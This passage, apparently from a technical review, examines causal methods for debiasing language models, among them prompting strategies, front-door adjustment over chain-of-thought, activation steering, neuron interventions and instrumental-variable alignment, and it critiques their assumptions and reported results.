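They tested it on WinoBias, the pronoun test that Yang and Feng used for word embeddings. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the harder half of the test, where grammar alone does not determine whom the pronoun refers to. The models are now several generations old.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, stereotyped | Ordinary prompt, reversed | Gap | DDP, stereotyped | DDP, reversed | Gap |
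|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 79.2 | 43.0 | 36.2 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.0 | 63.0 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 72.7 | 11.9 |
| Claude 2 | 92.1 | 67.6 | 24.6 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | 98.0 | 82.5 | 15.5 | 96.7 | 94.6 | 2.2 |

DDP shrank the gap in all four models, and by more than either of two common alternatives did. Asking the models to think step by step left gaps of 11 to 34 points. Giving them 16 solved examples, balanced between stereotyped and reversed sentences, narrowed the gap to 9.2 points in GPT-4 but widened it to almost 48 in GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. With DDP, accuracy averaged over both kinds of sentence rose from 61.1% to 73.6% for GPT-3 and from 90.2% to 95.7% for GPT-4, hardly changed for GPT-3.5, and fell from 79.9% to 74.6% for Claude 2.

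Much of this has a simpler explanation than selection. The stereotyped and reversed versions of a sentence differ only in the pronoun, so the neutral question in step 2 is the same for both. A model that always repeated its answer to that question would have a gap of zero, however many mistakes it made. GPT-3's final answer matched its answer to the neutral question about 98% of the time, and both were wrong in about a quarter of cases. GPT-3.5's answers matched only 87% of the time on reversed sentences and 92% on stereotyped ones, and it kept the largest gap. In effect, DDP has the model answer with the gender removed, much as placeholder prompts remove names, and then encourages it to keep that answer.

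### Combining the strategies

The effect of each strategy depends heavily on which others accompany it. For Claude 2, Li and colleagues report these results on the same half of WinoBias:

| Prompt | Stereotyped | Reversed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1 | 67.6 | 24.6 |
| III only | 83.6 | 55.8 | 27.8 |
| II and III | 79.3 | 75.1 | 4.2 |
| I and II | 75.2 | 74.1 | 1.1 |
| I, II and III | 79.9 | 78.9 | 1.0 |

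On its own, the instruction not to use gender made Claude 2 less accurate on both kinds of sentence and slightly widened the gap. Adding it to the other two strategies barely changed the gap but raised accuracy by almost five points, to about the level of the ordinary prompt.

Most of the reduction in GPT-4's gap came from the neutral fact. In a separate breakdown of its answers, the gap was 18.9 points with the ordinary prompt, somewhat larger than in the main results. Stating that the occupations were balanced reduced it only to 18.3, while supplying the neutral fact reduced it to 4.8. Using both reduced it to 2.2.

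Li and colleagues also kept the neutral fact in the prompt and varied the shares of men and women that GPT-3.5 was told to assume. The gap was 25.1 points when the shares fitted the stereotype, 14.7 when they were equal and 7.6 when the prompt counteracted the stereotype as strongly as possible. A model that fully applied the equal shares would have no basis for linking "she" with one occupation over the other. The 14.7-point gap is therefore evidence that GPT-3.5 did not properly consider the prompt in the sense the theorem requires.

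### Results for other groups

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) has questions about two people from different groups. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on nine characteristics, using the more than 16,000 questions whose text contains the answer. They first replaced the descriptions of the two people with "Person X" and "Person Y" and had the model answer. They then put this answer before the original question, with an instruction to ignore the characteristic. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 97.6% for socioeconomic status, from 69.0% to 97.7% for sexual orientation and from 72.3% to 88.7% for physical appearance. The method scored highest, or tied for highest, on every characteristic except disability, where giving the model eight solved examples worked better.

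These figures measure accuracy, not a difference between groups. A model can lose points on BBQ either by following a stereotype or by answering "unknown" when the text gives the answer. Li and colleagues left out the questions for which "unknown" is correct, so the results don't show whether the prompts stop GPT-4 from guessing by stereotype when the text doesn't give the answer.

Discrim-Eval compares groups using 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people of nine ages, three genders and five races, which makes 9,450 questions. Li and colleagues measured how much the probability of "yes" differed between the most and least favoured groups. Four instructions against discrimination from earlier work had uneven effects on four models. Adding to the prompt the model's own decision on the same case without demographic details reduced the differences further for all four models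 and for age, gender and race, but no prompt eliminated them.

### Front-door adjustment

Both the backdoor adjustment and Li and colleagues' strategies require some idea of what is causing the bias. Front-door adjustment uses a mediator instead, so it does not require measuring the confounder.

Suppose some job applicants take a training course, X. The course helps them pass a test, R, and passing the test helps them get hired, A. Ambition, U, makes people more likely to take the course and also impresses employers, but nobody has recorded it. These are invented results for 1,000 applicants:

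| Course | Test | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Passed | 400 | 320 |
| Yes | Failed | 100 | 50 |
| No | Passed | 100 | 50 |
| No | Failed | 400 | 80 |

Employers hired 74% of those who took the course and 26% of those who didn't. Some of this gap of 48 points comes from ambition. The front-door formula removes that part:

P(A | do(X = x)) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · Σₓ′ P(A | r, x′) · P(x′)

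The inner sum estimates the effect of the test on hiring. It averages over x′, meaning people with and without the course, in proportion to their numbers in the whole group. Half took the course, so the probability of being hired is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 after setting the test result to a pass and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 after setting it to a fail. The outer sum adds the effect of the course on the test:

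P(hired | do(course)) = 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59

P(hired | do(no course)) = 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.41

The course therefore raises the chance of being hired by 18 points, not 48. This calculation is valid under three conditions:

1. The mediator lies on every directed path from X to A, so the course helps people get hired only by helping them pass the test.
2. No open backdoor path connects X and the mediator, so ambition does not affect the test result except through the course.
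3. X blocks every backdoor path between the mediator and A.

If ambition also helps people pass the test, the second and third conditions both fail. The table could then arise even if the course were useless, because hidden differences between applicants that influence all three variables can produce any pattern of correlation among them.

### Written reasoning as the mediator

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, apply this formula to language models. X is the prompt, which contains solved examples and a question. A is the answer. U stands for biases from the training text that nobody can list or measure. The mediator R is the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The method has five steps:

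1. Have the model write 40 chains of thought for the question, with enough randomness to make them differ.
2. Turn each chain into a vector with BERT and sort the vectors into eight clusters.
3. Choose the chain nearest the centre of each cluster, and use the cluster's share of the 40 chains as P(r | x).
4. For each chosen chain, find training examples in which a model made a similar mistake. Show the model the wrong and the corrected reasoning for these examples, then have it improve the chosen chain and answer the question ten times. The share of each answer estimates P(A | do(r)).
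5. Multiply the two estimates, add them up over the clusters and choose the answer with the highest total.

One of their examples is a merchant who can buy jewellery for $5,000, which will gain 2.5%, or electronics for $8,000, which will gain 1.2%. The question is how much profit the better choice will bring, and the correct answer is $125, from the jewellery. In an ordinary vote among 40 chains, $96 won by 19 votes to 18, because many chains chose the electronics for their higher total value. Causal Prompting gave $125 a weight of 0.755 and $96 a weight of 0.1725.

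The details suggest that step 3 changed the result, rather than the adjustment for bias. Two of the eight chosen chains concluded $96, and after step 4 the model still gave that answer in 18 of 20 attempts. But the clusters those two chains represented contained only 7 of the 40 chains. If these are the same 40 chains as in the vote, at least 12 that concluded $96 were in clusters represented by a chain that concluded $125, so step 3 in effect counted them as votes for $125, which happened to be the right answer.

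Step 4 also departs from the formula. The inner sum averages over prompts, weighted by how common they are, while Causal Prompting picks the examples most similar to the chain in question. Zhang and colleagues explain that a prompt has no room for every example, so they use the most helpful ones. Choosing examples at random would be closer to an average, but it lowered Llama 3's accuracy on algebra problems from 62.8% to 53.0%, so the examples seem to help because they are relevant.

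### What Causal Prompting improved

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 on seven datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.

| Dataset | Task | Vote among 40 chains | Causal Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 82.4 | 88.0 |
| MATH | Algebra | 56.6 | 62.8 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| MuSiQue | Questions that combine several facts | 41.4 | 48.1 |
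| ABSA | Opinions about parts of a laptop | 75.9 | 79.1 |
| NLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| FEVER | Whether evidence supports a claim | 83.9 | 86.7 |

The gains are consistent across all three models. Causal Prompting generates more text than the vote, but Zhang and colleagues report that it also did better with equal compute. They apply the adjustment only when the 40 chains disagree enough, and the results in the table use the best threshold for each dataset. Applying it to every question in the last three tasks lowered accuracy considerably, because the pairs of wrong and corrected reasoning led the model to change correct answers to wrong ones.

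The bias in these tests is reliance on misleading wording. In the altered laptop reviews, for instance, the test adds complaints about other parts to a review that praises the screen, and a model that relies on the overall tone misjudges the reviewer's opinion of the screen. Llama 3's accuracy on altered reviews rose from 73.5% to 78.7%, while accuracy on the originals fell slightly, from 80.6% to 79.8%. This is good evidence of greater robustness to such changes but not evidence about social bias, and Zhang and colleagues did not run the method on WinoBias, BBQ or any similar test.

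### The adaptive version

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for Causal Prompting and extends its graph. The paper's system, ACPS, replaces full chains of thought with short sketches made up of equations or keywords joined by arrows. It uses nine sketches, four clusters and 12 final answers, compared with 40 chains, eight clusters and 80 answers in Causal Prompting.

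ACPS also has a second formula for questions that come with outside information E, such as a passage to read. E may influence both the question Q and the reasoning, which would break the second front-door condition. Conditional front-door adjustment solves this by applying the formula within each value of E:

P(A | do(Q)) = Σₑ P(e) · Σᵣ P(r | Q, e) · Σ_q P(A | r, q, e) · P(q | e)

A small classifier chooses between the two formulas. Other researchers had trained it to pick a style of sketch for each question, and Li, Xu and colleagues use it unchanged.

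They then drop the sum over q, on the grounds that the question is fixed and nobody intervenes on it. But do(Q) is an intervention on the question, and the sum over q is the part of the formula that removes confounding. Without it, and with E fixed as it is in their experiments, the formula becomes

Σᵣ P(r | Q, e) · P(A | r, Q, e) = P(A | Q, e)

which is the ordinary probability of the answer. In the training course example, the same shortcut gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74, the original figure with the effect of ambition still in it. Any improvement from ACPS must therefore come from something else, such as the varied sketches or the examples it retrieves.

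The results are mostly better than those of Causal Prompting. With GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 84.5% on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions, but fell from 84.2% to 81.5% on GSM8K. The two papers are hard to compare because Li, Xu and colleagues measured 38.1% on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 with an ordinary chain of thought, while Zhang and colleagues reported 74.1% for the older Llama 3. The seven datasets cover mathematics, common sense, reading and fact-checking, and again none tests for social bias.

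### Whether the front-door conditions hold

The first condition requires the written reasoning to carry the prompt's whole effect on the answer. The model can still read the question and examples when it writes the answer, so they can influence the answer directly. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which the answer did not follow from the written reasoning because models relied on an implicit conclusion instead. They use this finding to justify the hidden confounder U, but it is also evidence against treating the reasoning as a mediator. If the reasoning had no influence on the answer, front-door adjustment would estimate the prompt's effect as zero.

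The second condition fails if U influences both the prompt and the reasoning, and the third fails if U influences both the reasoning and the answer. The same pretrained model generates the reasoning and the answer, so a bias from its training could easily affect both.

Zhang and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but they defend the simpler graph. They argue that earlier work makes the same assumption and that a graph with more confounders would be very hard to handle. They also point to their examples, in which the model's reasoning is correct until the last step. Finally, they argue that using a variety of chains makes it less likely that one biased chain determines the answer, and that the corrected examples limit new bias. Li, Xu and colleagues defend ACPS with similar arguments.

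The point about the last step is the strongest of these, since it would place the bias after most of the reasoning. But it rests on a few examples, and in the merchant's case the mistaken comparison of total values appears in the written reasoning. Variety helps against errors that differ from chain to chain, but not against a model bias that affects all 40.

The arrow from U to the prompt is a more basic problem. People write the prompts, and the model's training does not influence what they write. Running a model on a chosen prompt is already the do-operation, so P(A | do(X)) equals P(A | X) and there is no confounding to remove. A shortcut the model learned in training is part of the prompt's effect on the answer, so even a perfect estimate of that effect would include it. The arrow makes more sense in a graph of how people wrote the training text, where a topic can influence both the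 wording of a question and its answer, but Causal Prompting estimates its probabilities by sampling the model.

### Social bias in the reasoning itself

If a model's reasoning contains stereotypes, using that reasoning as a mediator will pass them on to the answer. *BiasCause* (Xie, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for such stereotypes by having models draw a causal graph along with each answer. A graph counts as biased if it has a path from a group characteristic to an outcome that should not depend on it, such as intelligence or access to education. A graph counts as mistaken if it contains a false causal link, such as one from a person's name to their personality.

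The test has 1,788 questions about eight characteristics. Of these, 800 invite a stereotype, for example by asking who is more likely to care for elderly parents. Another 400 questions, such as who made up most of the workforce in early textile mills, have a factual answer that names a group. The remaining 588 give only a name and ask for a suitable job, field of study or personality trait.

| Model | Questions that invite a stereotype | Factual questions | Questions about names |
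|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 10.2% | 92.1% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.6% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.8% | 92.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |

Almost every wrong answer to the first kind of question came with a biased graph. On the questions about names, 46.4% to 62.5% of wrong answers came with a graph that was both mistaken and biased. In these cases, the model first inferred a group from the name and then applied a stereotype. Zhang and colleagues assume the opposite pattern, in which the reasoning is sound until the last step.

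The low scores exaggerate how often models show bias in ordinary use, because Xie and colleagues had a model write questions that other models would be likely to answer with bias, and the questions call for a group as the answer. Asking for a causal graph also affected the scores of two models. Without that request, accuracy on questions that invite a stereotype was 27.1% for Gemini and 30.0% for Claude.

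The scoring is also open to dispute. A model that answers "women" to the question about elderly parents is marked wrong, even though the question can be read as asking who provides most care at present. In their work on difference awareness, Wang and colleagues treat the ability to report such differences as desirable. A graph in which gender influences caregiving may likewise describe social expectations without endorsing them. The questions about names are better evidence, because a first name is a poor basis for recommending a job however the question is read.

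When models avoided the stereotype, they refused and explained why, attributed the outcome to something other than group membership, or added enough context to make the answer factual. Most of Llama's correct answers to questions that invite a stereotype were refusals (68.4%), while most of Gemma's avoided naming a group (85.7%).

It is unclear whether the graphs produced the answers or only justified them afterwards. To check, Xie and colleagues had Gemma answer 72 questions again, this time drawing the graph before answering. It gave the same answer in 65 cases. They take this as a sign that the graphs did not mainly justify answers after the fact, but a model whose answer was fixed from the start would also give the same one in either order. A stronger test would alter the graph, for example by deleting the path from gender, and check whether the model's answer changed.

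## Setting activations inside the model

Researchers can run such a test in an open model by overwriting its activations. They first did this to find out where a model processes gender. Later methods overwrite activations while the model is in use, which changes its answers without retraining it or altering the prompt.

### Direct and indirect effects in GPT-2

*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to GPT-2. In its causal graph, the input is the cause, the predicted continuation is the outcome, and some part of the network is the mediator. The mediator can be a neuron, which is one number in a word's vector at a particular layer, or an attention head, which controls how much a word's vector takes from each of the words before it.

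To study neurons, they put 169 occupations into 17 templates, which gave 2,873 openings such as "The nurse said that". They measured bias as a ratio:

y = P(pronoun that goes against the stereotype) / P(pronoun that fits it)

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so y was 0.14. After "The man said that", it gave "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so y was 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional change in y, which is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 = 92.6.

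Two more runs divide this effect for a neuron z in the occupation's vector:

- For the natural direct effect, the input is "The man said that", but z keeps the value it had with "nurse".
- For the natural indirect effect, the input is "The nurse said that", but z takes the value it had with "man".

Suppose y is 12.6 in the first run and 0.21 in the second (both numbers are invented). The direct effect is then 12.6 / 0.14 − 1 = 89, and the indirect effect is 0.21 / 0.14 − 1 = 0.5. They add up to 89.5 instead of 92.6 because the influence of z depends on the activations of the other neurons.

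A large indirect effect does not prove that a neuron encodes a stereotype. A model with no bias about nurses would have y = 1 after "nurse", but it should still predict "he" after "man". If y were 13.1 after "man", the total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" would be 12.1. Some of the neurons that produce this effect would encode only that a man is male.

The test for attention heads avoids this problem. One of its sentences is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). The intervention changes "she" to "he". The pronoun is no evidence of who is meant, so the total effect would be zero in an unbiased model.

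On these WinoBias sentences, the total effect was 0.25 in the small version of GPT-2 and 1.05 in the largest. But Vig and colleagues had first removed the sentences with a negative effect, and then the quarter of the rest with the smallest effects. For all the sentences, the effects were 0.12 and 0.66, as they report in a longer version of the paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020).

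### Where the effect was concentrated

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. Transplanting the attention weights of only 10 heads had as much effect as transplanting all 144, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. One of the strongest heads linked the pronoun to the person who fitted the stereotype, another linked it to the words just after the mention of that person, and a third linked it to the other person.

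Setting 4% of the neurons was enough to match the full effect, and most of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer. This is less surprising given that the embeddings make up just under 8% of the neurons considered, and replacing the whole embedding for "nurse" with the one for "man" is the same as changing the word.

In the longer version of their paper, Vig and colleagues also report that neurons in GPT-2 small had a much larger effect together than separately. The indirect effects of single neurons added up to 4.0, but transplanting all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Ranking neurons by their separate effects can therefore miss combinations that matter. Attention heads were more independent, and the sums of their separate effects were within about 11% of the joint effect.

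A version of GPT-2 with random parameters had almost no total effect, so the pattern comes from training. Two other models that predict the next word also had a few dominant heads. In BERT, the concentration of the effect depended on how the continuations were scored.

### Why there is no hidden confounder

Vig and colleagues carried out the do-operation directly in GPT-2, running the same sentence under each intervention with everything else unchanged. The effects therefore need no adjustment for a hidden confounder, such as ambition in the training course example.

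Setting an activation shows whether it affects the output, but not what it represents. A neuron that changes the pronoun may also carry information about age, grammar or the job itself, and overwriting the neuron changes that information too. An effect measured in 17 templates may also differ in ordinary text. Both uncertainties matter more once developers use these interventions to correct a model.

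### FairSteer

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, add a fixed vector to the activations whenever a detector finds signs of bias. The method has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to distinguish biased from unbiased answers by the activation at the last token. An answer counts as biased if it follows the stereotype and as unbiased if it is neutral.
2. Compute a steering vector from 110 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the biased answer and the other with the unbiased one. The vector is the average difference between their activations.
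3. When the model is in use, run the classifier at one chosen layer. If it gives the activation less than a 50% chance of being unbiased, add the vector.

In symbols, with a for the activation and v for the vector:

v = average of [a(unbiased prompt) − a(biased prompt)]

adjusted a = a + v

The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would push the model toward biased answers. This is probably a mistake, since the text describes a vector from biased to unbiased activations.

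The classifier was most accurate in the middle layers, at above 90%. The chosen layer was between 13 and 15 in all six models. The table shows results before and after steering. The BBQ bias score is 0 if wrong guesses don't lean toward stereotypes, and here it covers only questions whose text doesn't contain the answer. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Model | BBQ accuracy (%) | BBQ bias score | MMLU accuracy (%) |
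|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.2 → 46.3 | 2.44 → 1.04 | 47.1 → 46.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6 → 74.0 | 5.86 → −0.82 | 53.5 → 53.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 → 90.2 | 13.62 → 1.46 | 68.4 → 68.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3 → 65.4 | 6.78 → 1.47 | 49.9 → 49.6 |
| Vicuna 13B | 63.7 → 77.7 | 4.97 → 0.10 | 55.9 → 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2 → 73.4 | 10.30 → 3.75 | 61.9 → 62.0 |

The intervention did very little harm to other abilities. Scores on two sets of science questions, ARC and OpenBookQA, also changed by no more than 0.2 points. The detector does much to limit the harm. When Li and colleagues removed it and added the vector every time, Llama 3's bias score fell further, to 0.71, but its accuracy on BBQ dropped to 62.2%, below that of the untreated model.

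The BBQ results probably overstate how well the method works. The detector's data included 58,492 BBQ questions, as many as the whole test contains, and the steering vector also came from BBQ. The data included 10,266 MMLU questions too, so the detector was trained not to trigger steering on questions like these.

UNQOVER is a better check because it was not used to build the method. Its questions leave out the information needed to answer them. Without solved examples in the prompt, accuracy rose by 8 to 37 points across the six models, although a competing prompt-based method did better on four of them.

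The steering vector may represent declining to answer more than it represents fairness, because in the steering pairs the biased answer names a person and the unbiased one is "Not enough information". This would explain the large gains on UNQOVER, where declining is correct. It would also explain why accuracy falls on BBQ when the detector is not used, since many BBQ questions can be answered from the text.

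### Bi-directional Bias Attribution

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, overwrite individual neurons instead of adding a vector. They first look for words that make the model guess a person's group. GPT-4 suggests candidates, which go into templates such as "The gender of this sensitive person is". For each word, they average the model's probabilities for the groups over all templates and compute the entropy:

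H = −Σ p(group) · log p(group)

With two groups, the entropy H is 0.69 if the model assigns them equal probability and 0.33 if it assigns one of them 90%. The words with the lowest entropy are the strongest cues. For gender in Llama 3.1, the strongest adjective cues were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet".

Next, they look for the neurons responsible, using the values that enter the model's final layer, which turns a vector into a score for every possible next word. The forward version of the method starts from the cue and has the model predict the group. It raises each neuron from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and adds up the effect on 1/H:

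score of neuron h = h̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂(1/H)/∂h dα, with h set to α·h̄

Here h̄ is the neuron's actual value. A high score means the neuron makes the model more certain about the group. The backward version starts from the group and has the model choose among the cue words. Its score measures how much the neuron adds to the difference between the model's choices for different groups.

Finally, Lin and colleagues set the highest-scoring neurons to a constant C in every sentence. Vig and colleagues used a value from another run, whereas this constant doesn't depend on the input, so the intervention also removes anything else the neurons contributed to the choice of word. Lin and colleagues chose the share of neurons, from 10% to 40% of the layer, and the constant, from −2 to 2, by trying all the combinations.

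The table shows results for Llama 3.1 on StereoSet. Each cell gives the percentage of stereotyped choices (ideally 50), then the percentage of meaningful ones.

| Topic | Untreated | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 77.3 / 100.0 | 68.8 / 100.0 | 69.8 / 98.4 |
| Nationality | 68.4 / 98.1 | 64.9 / 97.1 | 63.2 / 95.4 |
| Profession | 77.0 / 97.5 | 67.9 / 96.1 | 71.6 / 95.6 |
| Religion | 56.9 / 91.1 | 51.4 / 93.7 | 49.3 / 92.4 |

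Bias fell on every topic, and language ability fell slightly on three of them. Stronger settings reduced both bias and language ability. With 40% of the neurons at −2, the forward version lowered the gender figure to 46.2%, but the model chose the meaningful option only 71.1% of the time. Lin and colleagues prove that the size of the change in the output limits the change in bias. In the extreme case, a model that answers at random is unbiased but useless. Lin and colleagues report no test of general knowledge such as MMLU.

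Lin and colleagues may have chosen their settings on the same questions they used for the test. They say they divided StereoSet into halves, one for choosing settings and one for testing, except for religion, which had too few questions. But their tables of trial settings contain almost exactly the same scores as the final results on all four topics.

On BBQ, the backward version raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on questions the text doesn't answer from 54.5% to 74.5%, while accuracy on the other questions fell from 91.2% to 89.0%. Most of the gain came from questions about nationality, where accuracy rose from 33.8% to 74.7%. On questions about gender, it rose only from 69.1% to 70.7%, while Dual Directional Prompting reached 81.5%.

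The method did best on a fill-in-the-blank form of WinoBias. Llama 3.1 originally chose the stereotyped pronoun 62.6% of the time, and the backward version reduced this to 50.5%. For Llama 3.2, the figure fell from 95.7% to 51.5%.

To check that the choice of neurons mattered, Lin and colleagues also overwrote random ones. In Llama 3.1, this left the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped choices at about 25 points with the forward settings. In Llama 3.2, however, it removed about two fifths of the gap, narrowing it from 91 points to 54. Overwriting the selected neurons narrowed it much further, to 19 points with the forward version and 3 with the backward one.

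### Whether a direction represents only the attribute

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors can be confounded. A common way to make one is to subtract the activations for "I hate talking about weddings" from those for "I love talking about weddings". The topic can affect the result even though only one word differs, because models learn from their training text that weddings are happy occasions. Chu and colleagues' causal graph therefore includes an arrow from the topic to the part of the activation that is supposed to represent only "love" or "hate". As evidence, they show that neutral prompts without a steering word already lean toward one side.

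That evidence does not establish confounding, because a lean that is the same in both sentences cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose "love" adds 1 to an activation, "hate" subtracts 1 and "weddings" adds 0.5. The two sentences then have values of 1.5 and −0.5, and the difference is 2, the same as without weddings. The topic distorts the vector only if it changes the effect of the steering word. If "hate" subtracts only 0.6 in a sentence about weddings, the difference is 1.6, and the vector is too weak for other topics. The doubt is therefore justified, but it should be about whether a vector from one set of sentences works for another.

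The proposed remedy, LLMGuardrail, trains a small added block that replaces the activations in selected layers. A second network tries to predict from the topic part of the prompt whether the output will be desirable, and training adjusts the block so that this prediction fails. Another part of the training keeps the output close to the original. The steering vector then comes from the new activations. In use, the method strengthens whatever part of an activation lies along the vector v:

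adjusted a = a + β · (a · v / ‖v‖²) · v

The recommended β is about 2, so the formula as printed triples that part even if it points in the wrong direction.

On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, the share of toxic outputs from Llama 2 7B fell from 43.6% to 13.0%. Without the training against the second network, it fell only to 25.4%, so this training seems to help. The experiment labelled "bias" is less informative because it measures the average sentiment of texts about all groups together, which could rise even if the differences between groups grew.

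Chu and colleagues also built a vector from prompts about women and tested it on prompts about five other groups. Toxic outputs became rarer for all five, but by different amounts. For Llama 2 7B, the rate fell from 69.7% to 42.6% for prompts about Latino people. It fell from 19.2% to zero for prompts about Jewish people because the model refused all of them. The gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank only from 50 percentage points to 43.

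The same doubt applies to individual neurons. In *I Can Debias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention neurons that respond differently when a model gives a biased answer and when it avoids one. Switching off these neurons, which hold less than 2% of the model's parameters, reduced Llama 3's average accuracy from 66.6% to 2.3% on BBQ questions that can't be answered from the context. Switching off a similar random selection reduced it only to 59.9%.

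These neurons are not specific to one protected attribute. Those found with questions about one attribute, such as age, also affected the answers about every other attribute, sometimes more strongly. Zhang and colleagues interpret them as a general mechanism for avoiding bias. Since the right answer to all these questions is that the text doesn't give enough information, they could also be neurons for recognising or expressing that information is missing.

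### From templates to ordinary text

Vig and colleagues warn that a limited set of templates cannot cover every form of gender bias, and that their English results may not hold in other languages. Each template also contained only one word indicating gender, while a real document may contain many.

FairSteer's vector came from multiple-choice questions, and its effect on other kinds of text was uneven. GPT-4 rated the models' continuations of passages about social groups for stereotyping, on a scale from 0 to 100. Steering lowered the score from 20.3 to 14.2 for Vicuna 13B, but only from 19.4 to 19.2 for Llama 3. On CrowS-Pairs, the six models preferred the stereotyped sentence 68% to 71% of the time, and steering reduced this by no more than 1.5 points.

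The résumé experiments by Karvonen and Marks are more encouraging, since editing the representation of race reduced a gap that appeared under realistic hiring conditions. Lin and colleagues also tested longer texts with Bias-in-Bios, in which a model identifies a person's occupation from a biography. Llama 3.1's accuracy in identifying a given occupation typically differed by 28.5 points between men and women. The backward version reduced this gap to 6.5 points, while overall accuracy fell from 72.4% to 71.2%. The forward version reduced the gap only to 26.4 points, although the two versions had performed about equally well on StereoSet's short sentences.

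## Using the reward model as an instrumental variable

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, unlike the methods that overwrite activations, and the reward model's scores determine which outputs become more likely. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Aligning as Debiasing* that the reward model can also serve as an instrumental variable, which researchers normally use when they can't observe a confounder. Their method, Causality-Aware Alignment (CAA), reduced toxicity more than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but the causal explanation for that result is much weaker than the result itself.

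### The three conditions and the ratio estimate

Suppose a company wants to know whether friendly replies make people more likely to return to its chatbot. Comparing return rates after friendly and unfriendly replies could mislead. People who ask about relationships may get friendlier replies than people who ask about tax, and they may also return more often regardless of tone. The kind of question is then a confounder, and the company may have no good record of it.

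The company could instead flip a coin for each user and give half of them a chatbot with an extra instruction to be friendly. The coin flip is an instrumental variable if it meets three conditions:

1. Relevance: it moves the cause. Here, the instruction has to make replies friendlier.
2. Exclusion: it affects the outcome only through the cause. The instruction must not change anything else that matters to users, such as the length of the replies.
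3. Independence: it shares no common cause with the outcome. A fair coin guarantees this.

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, describe the random assignment of users to different algorithms as an instrument of this kind. They compare it to changing a chatbot's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to promote friendliness, which makes replies friendlier on average, though not every reply becomes friendlier.

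In an invented example, 30% of users get a friendly reply without the instruction and 70% with it. The share who return is 50% without the instruction and 60% with it. The instrument therefore moves the cause by 0.4 and the outcome by 0.1:

effect = change in outcome / change in cause = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

Of every 100 users, the instruction gave 40 a friendly reply they would not otherwise have had. If it affects returns only through friendliness, those 40 users account for all 10 extra returns, so a friendly reply raised their chance of returning by 25 percentage points (0.25). If the effect varies between users, 0.25 is the average for those 40, provided that the instruction made nobody's reply less friendly. The kind of question no longer distorts the estimate, because the coin flip spreads questions about tax and relationships evenly over both halves.

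Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the general formula, where Z is the instrument, D the cause and Y the outcome:

effect = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D)

For the coin flip, the covariances are 0.025 and 0.1, so the result is again 0.25.

A small violation of the exclusion condition can badly bias the estimate. Suppose the instruction also makes replies shorter, and shorter replies add 0.02 to the return rate. The estimate is then too high by 0.02 / 0.4 = 0.05. If the instruction had moved friendliness by only 0.04, the error would have been 0.5. The company can check relevance in its own data, but it needs an argument from outside the data to support exclusion. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026), which has language models propose and criticise possible instruments, describes finding valid ones as very difficult.

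### The graph behind Causality-Aware Alignment

Xia and colleagues begin with an example in which a language model continues the nontoxic prompt "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone" with "being ignorant". They suggest that the model has learned to follow phrases expressing certainty with insults because the two often occur near each other in the training text.

Their causal graph has four variables: the training data U, the language model L, the prompt X and the output Y. The arrows are:

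U → L, U → X, X → L, X → Y, L → Y

The arrow from U to X means that the training data influence how people write prompts. The arrow from X to L means that the prompt influences the model, for which they cite research on models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. The graph has two backdoor paths between the model and its output:

L ← U → X → Y

L ← X → Y

Xia and colleagues therefore treat both the training data and the prompt as confounders. They add the reward model R with a single arrow, R → L, and require that it not inherit biases from the training data or the prompt (independence) and that it influence the output only through the language model (exclusion). They don't list relevance, but that condition is easy to accept because training on the reward model's scores changes the language model.

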